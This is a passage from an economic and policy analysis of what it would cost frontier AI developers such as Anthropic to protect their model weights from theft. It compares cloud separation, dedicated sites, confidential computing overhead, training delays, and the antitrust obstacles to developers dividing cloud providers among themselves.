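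Anthropic would keep some of this because some customers would buy directly, and it would no longer pay the cloud companies' fees on those sales. Its fees to partners, which are mostly but perhaps not all cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the hyperscalers received the whole increase, they kept roughly a third of what their customers paid for Claude. Anthropic presumably accepts these fees because it thinks it would otherwise lose even more, or because it needs the same companies' chips.

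A provider can also sell a model without holding its weights, as Microsoft seems to have done when Claude first appeared in Foundry. Anthropic could try to arrange the same with every provider except the one that hosts Claude. Some customers would object because they want the model to run in the cloud where they already keep their data. The providers might object too, because they would earn less from hosting. If this cost Anthropic a tenth of its cloud sales, it would lose about $780 million in half a year.

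Relying on one provider would also weaken Anthropic's bargaining position, because it could not quickly move to another. Anthropic already warns investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models, and that it would suffer if a supplier reduced its computing capacity or raised the price.

### What a developer's own site adds to the bill

Anthropic has signed five-year leases worth $125.2 billion before interest under its Anthropic Direct plan, according to UA.News. Anthropic would have to pay for computing power anyway, so most of that sum is not a cost of security. The security cost is whatever Anthropic spends on its own sites beyond what it would spend on rented capacity.

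Anthropic's arrangements show several of these extra costs. It may pay some of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion of notes that can convert into shares, at a standard interest rate of 9%. Issuing the full amount would cost about $3.8 billion a year in interest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the company has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Observer cites a Financial Times report of a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which Reuters could not verify.

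IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) explains that separate leases for buildings and chips give Anthropic some flexibility. They also expose the company to mismatches. For example, its 20-year lease on a data campus in Kentucky will outlast several generations of chips. New sites are also slow to open because permits, lawsuits, power connections and equipment shortages can all delay them, so a developer that discovers a weakness at its provider cannot fix it quickly by building elsewhere.

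### Isolated facilities and idle chips

A developer could get an isolated facility sooner if its existing provider converted a building. The provider would need separate administrators, identity services and key services, and would have to install security fixes there without its usual automatic connections. This could slow repairs, and fast repairs are one of the advantages of a large cloud. Hyperscalers already run isolated regions for governments, but the prices of ordinary services there would be a poor guide to the cost of a dedicated building full of AI chips.

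The largest cost may be idle equipment. Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool, so it can use chips to serve customers during the day and give them to researchers at night. A developer can't reassign isolated chips as freely. If a developer spent $10 billion a year on computing, put half of that into isolated facilities, and a tenth of that half stood idle as a result, it would waste $500 million a year, or 5% of the whole bill, even if the provider charged no premium for isolation.

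### How much confidential computing slows AI chips

Customer-held keys are much cheaper than any of the measures above, but a developer needs a reliable system for releasing them, because an outage in that system would stop machines from loading the model. Keeping fewer copies of the model may save money, though distant users might wait longer for answers. Confidential computing is the main cost of this option, and the amount depends on the chips, the software and the workload.

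*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested an eight-chip Nvidia B200 machine with its confidential mode on and off. Turning the mode on slowed answers to users' requests by about 1% to 3% with well-tuned software, but could slow them by 30% to 40% with standard software.

Confidential mode hardly slowed the calculations themselves, and the delays came from encrypting messages. Each instruction sent to a chip took about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when the software sends hundreds of small instructions for every step. In one test, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode, but bundling the instructions reduced the difference to 4%. Delays from encrypting traffic between chips were harder to avoid. A model spread over four chips lost about 1.5% of its speed, and the same model spread over eight lost about 3%.

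Training requires constant communication between chips, and it was 10% to 13% slower on the eight-chip machine. Frontier training uses thousands of chips in many machines, which Asad and Grunseid did not test. They expect traffic between machines to be harder to protect efficiently. They also assumed the hardware was secure. Both work at a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the technology's slowdown looks small, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

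Older chips seem to do worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two fairly small models on one H100, an earlier Nvidia chip, rented from Google Cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, total output fell by about 15% for one model and 17% for the other. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity. Their software may not have been tuned as Asad and Grunseid's was, so the chip may not explain the whole difference.

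Confidential computing slows a GPU most when models are loaded repeatedly, because the machine has to encrypt and decrypt the weights each time. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one H100 that kept swapping models in and out processed 45% to 70% more work with confidential mode off. A popular frontier model usually stays loaded, so this result matters less for its developer.

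These measurements allow a rough estimate of the added cost for a developer with a $10 billion computing bill. If the developer uses about a third of its computing to serve users, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, a 2% overhead on serving costs about $70 million a year, and a 12% overhead on everything else costs about $800 million.

Protecting only the models that serve customers costs under 1% of the bill, but leaves unreleased models unprotected. Protecting those as well raises the cost to nearly 9%, and perhaps more for very large training runs.

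### What a month's delay costs

Security work can also delay a new model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed a new frontier model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by more than a month to better protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft.

Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, but there is no public figure for what this pause cost. Existing models kept earning money during the pause, so the loss is the extra revenue the new model would have earned in that month. In the third quarter Anthropic took in about $17 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. If the new model eventually raised that by 20%, a month's delay would cost about $1.1 billion in revenue. It might cost much more if a rival released a similar model first and kept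 the customers.

The delay is good evidence that a developer will make a large sacrifice to protect its own weights, but not that it would do so to make joint theft less likely.

### When the extra cost would pay

Suppose three developers each have an annual computing bill of $10 billion and pay 5% more to separate their weights. Together they spend an extra $1.5 billion a year. Whether this is worthwhile depends on their current arrangement. The table uses *c* = 1% and assumes that every compromise yields all the weights at the provider. *H*(*k*) is again the public harm from the theft of *k* developers' weights.

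| Change | The extra $1.5 billion a year pays if |
|---|---|
| From one shared provider to one provider each | *H*(3) exceeds 3*H*(1) by about $150 billion |
| From full copies at the same three providers to one provider each | *H*(3) exceeds *H*(1) by about $50 billion |
| From full copies at the same three providers to one shared provider | *H*(3) exceeds about $76 billion |

The $150 billion figure is $1.5 billion divided by 1%. It is about 15% of what Anthropic would be worth at the top of the price range for its shares. If the models are close substitutes, though, stealing three at once does less harm than stealing them in three separate thefts, and no amount of harm would justify paying to move from a shared provider to separate ones.

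Reducing the number of copies is easier to justify. If *H*(3) is 1.2 times *H*(1), moving each developer from three providers to one is worth the cost once a single theft causes about $250 billion of harm. Moving all three developers to one shared provider for the same cost is worthwhile at about $63 billion, although there may be no provider with room for all of them.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed probabilities and equally on the size of the computing bill. If *c* is 6%, the $150 billion threshold falls to about $25 billion. If only one compromise in ten yields the weights, and the developers then lose them together, the threshold rises to $1.5 trillion. Observer reports that Anthropic's commitments include $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Three developers with bills of that size would pay an extra $10.6 billion a year, which raises the threshold at *c*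 = 1% to more than $1 trillion.

Cheaper measures are worth their cost at much lower levels of harm. If the three developers share one provider and each spends $70 million a year on confidential computing for serving, the total is $210 million a year. If this halves the chance that a compromise yields all three models, the spending is justified when the theft of all three would cause at least about $42 billion of harm. However, confidential computing for serving would achieve little if the same provider also held readable copies of the models for training.

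### Whether leaving a hyperscaler would make theft easier

Developers that leave a hyperscaler may end up with weaker security. The Treasury thought large providers' scale could support more investment in security, and that clouds, if customers set them up properly, could offer protections unavailable in customers' own buildings. A developer that ran its own site would have more to set up and no provider to catch its mistakes.

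This is a strong objection to leaving a single hyperscaler. If three developers moved from one shared provider to their own sites, and each site were twice as likely to be compromised, total harm would fall only if *H*(3) were more than about six times *H*(1). A ratio that high seems very unlikely for theft.

The objection is weaker for a developer that has full copies at three hyperscalers, because it already has a 2.97% yearly chance of theft. It could replace all three with one site almost three times as likely to be compromised as a hyperscaler without raising that chance. If all three developers moved to separate sites in this way and deleted the old copies, the chance that two or more lost their weights in a year would fall from 2.97% to about 0.26%.

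We don't know whether a developer's own site would be two or three times as risky as a hyperscaler, or less risky. A site used only to store and train models would have no other tenants and fewer connections to defend than a public cloud. But it would start with new staff, new contractors and untested procedures. The case for a separate site seems strongest for unreleased models, which don't have to handle public requests, and weaker for models that serve customers around the world, where a hyperscaler's experience is harder to replace.

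### Who would pay

A developer has little reason to pay for separation alone. If it leaves a shared provider for an equally secure competitor, it pays an extra $500 million a year on a $10 billion bill, but its own risk of theft stays the same and the benefit goes to others.

Keeping fewer copies is different because it protects the developer that does it. Going from three providers to one cuts the developer's yearly risk of losing its weights by almost two percentage points. If the change costs $500 million a year, it makes commercial sense when losing the weights would cost the company more than about $25 billion. Some developers might do this unprompted if they could find enough chips.

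Developers may be more willing to pay if their competitors must pay too. Anthropic already takes this position on slowing down AI development. According to thezvi, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but wants its other proposals to apply across the industry. Governments could require every frontier developer to separate, or pay for part of the separation, perhaps through their own contracts for AI services. Since most of the benefit would go to the public, there is a reasonable case for public money.

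The developers could also agree to use different providers, for example Amazon for Anthropic and Microsoft for OpenAI, but this would be legally dangerous. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to divide a market as illegal without considering its purpose. Courts could view an agreement to divide suppliers similarly, because the cloud companies would no longer compete for each developer's business. EU law expressly prohibits agreements between companies to share "sources of supply", although it allows exceptions where consumers benefit and the restriction is necessary.

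A security motive might not be enough to satisfy antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Anthropic has told investors that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny.

An agreement on minimum standards, such as who may hold encryption keys, would probably be legally safer because each developer could still choose its own provider. A legal requirement would be safer still. A government body with a register of where weights are stored could privately tell a developer that it shares a key service with a rival, and let the developer decide what to do. But the body would have to avoid passing one developer's plans to another, or a court might see the arrangement as an indirect agreement between the developers.
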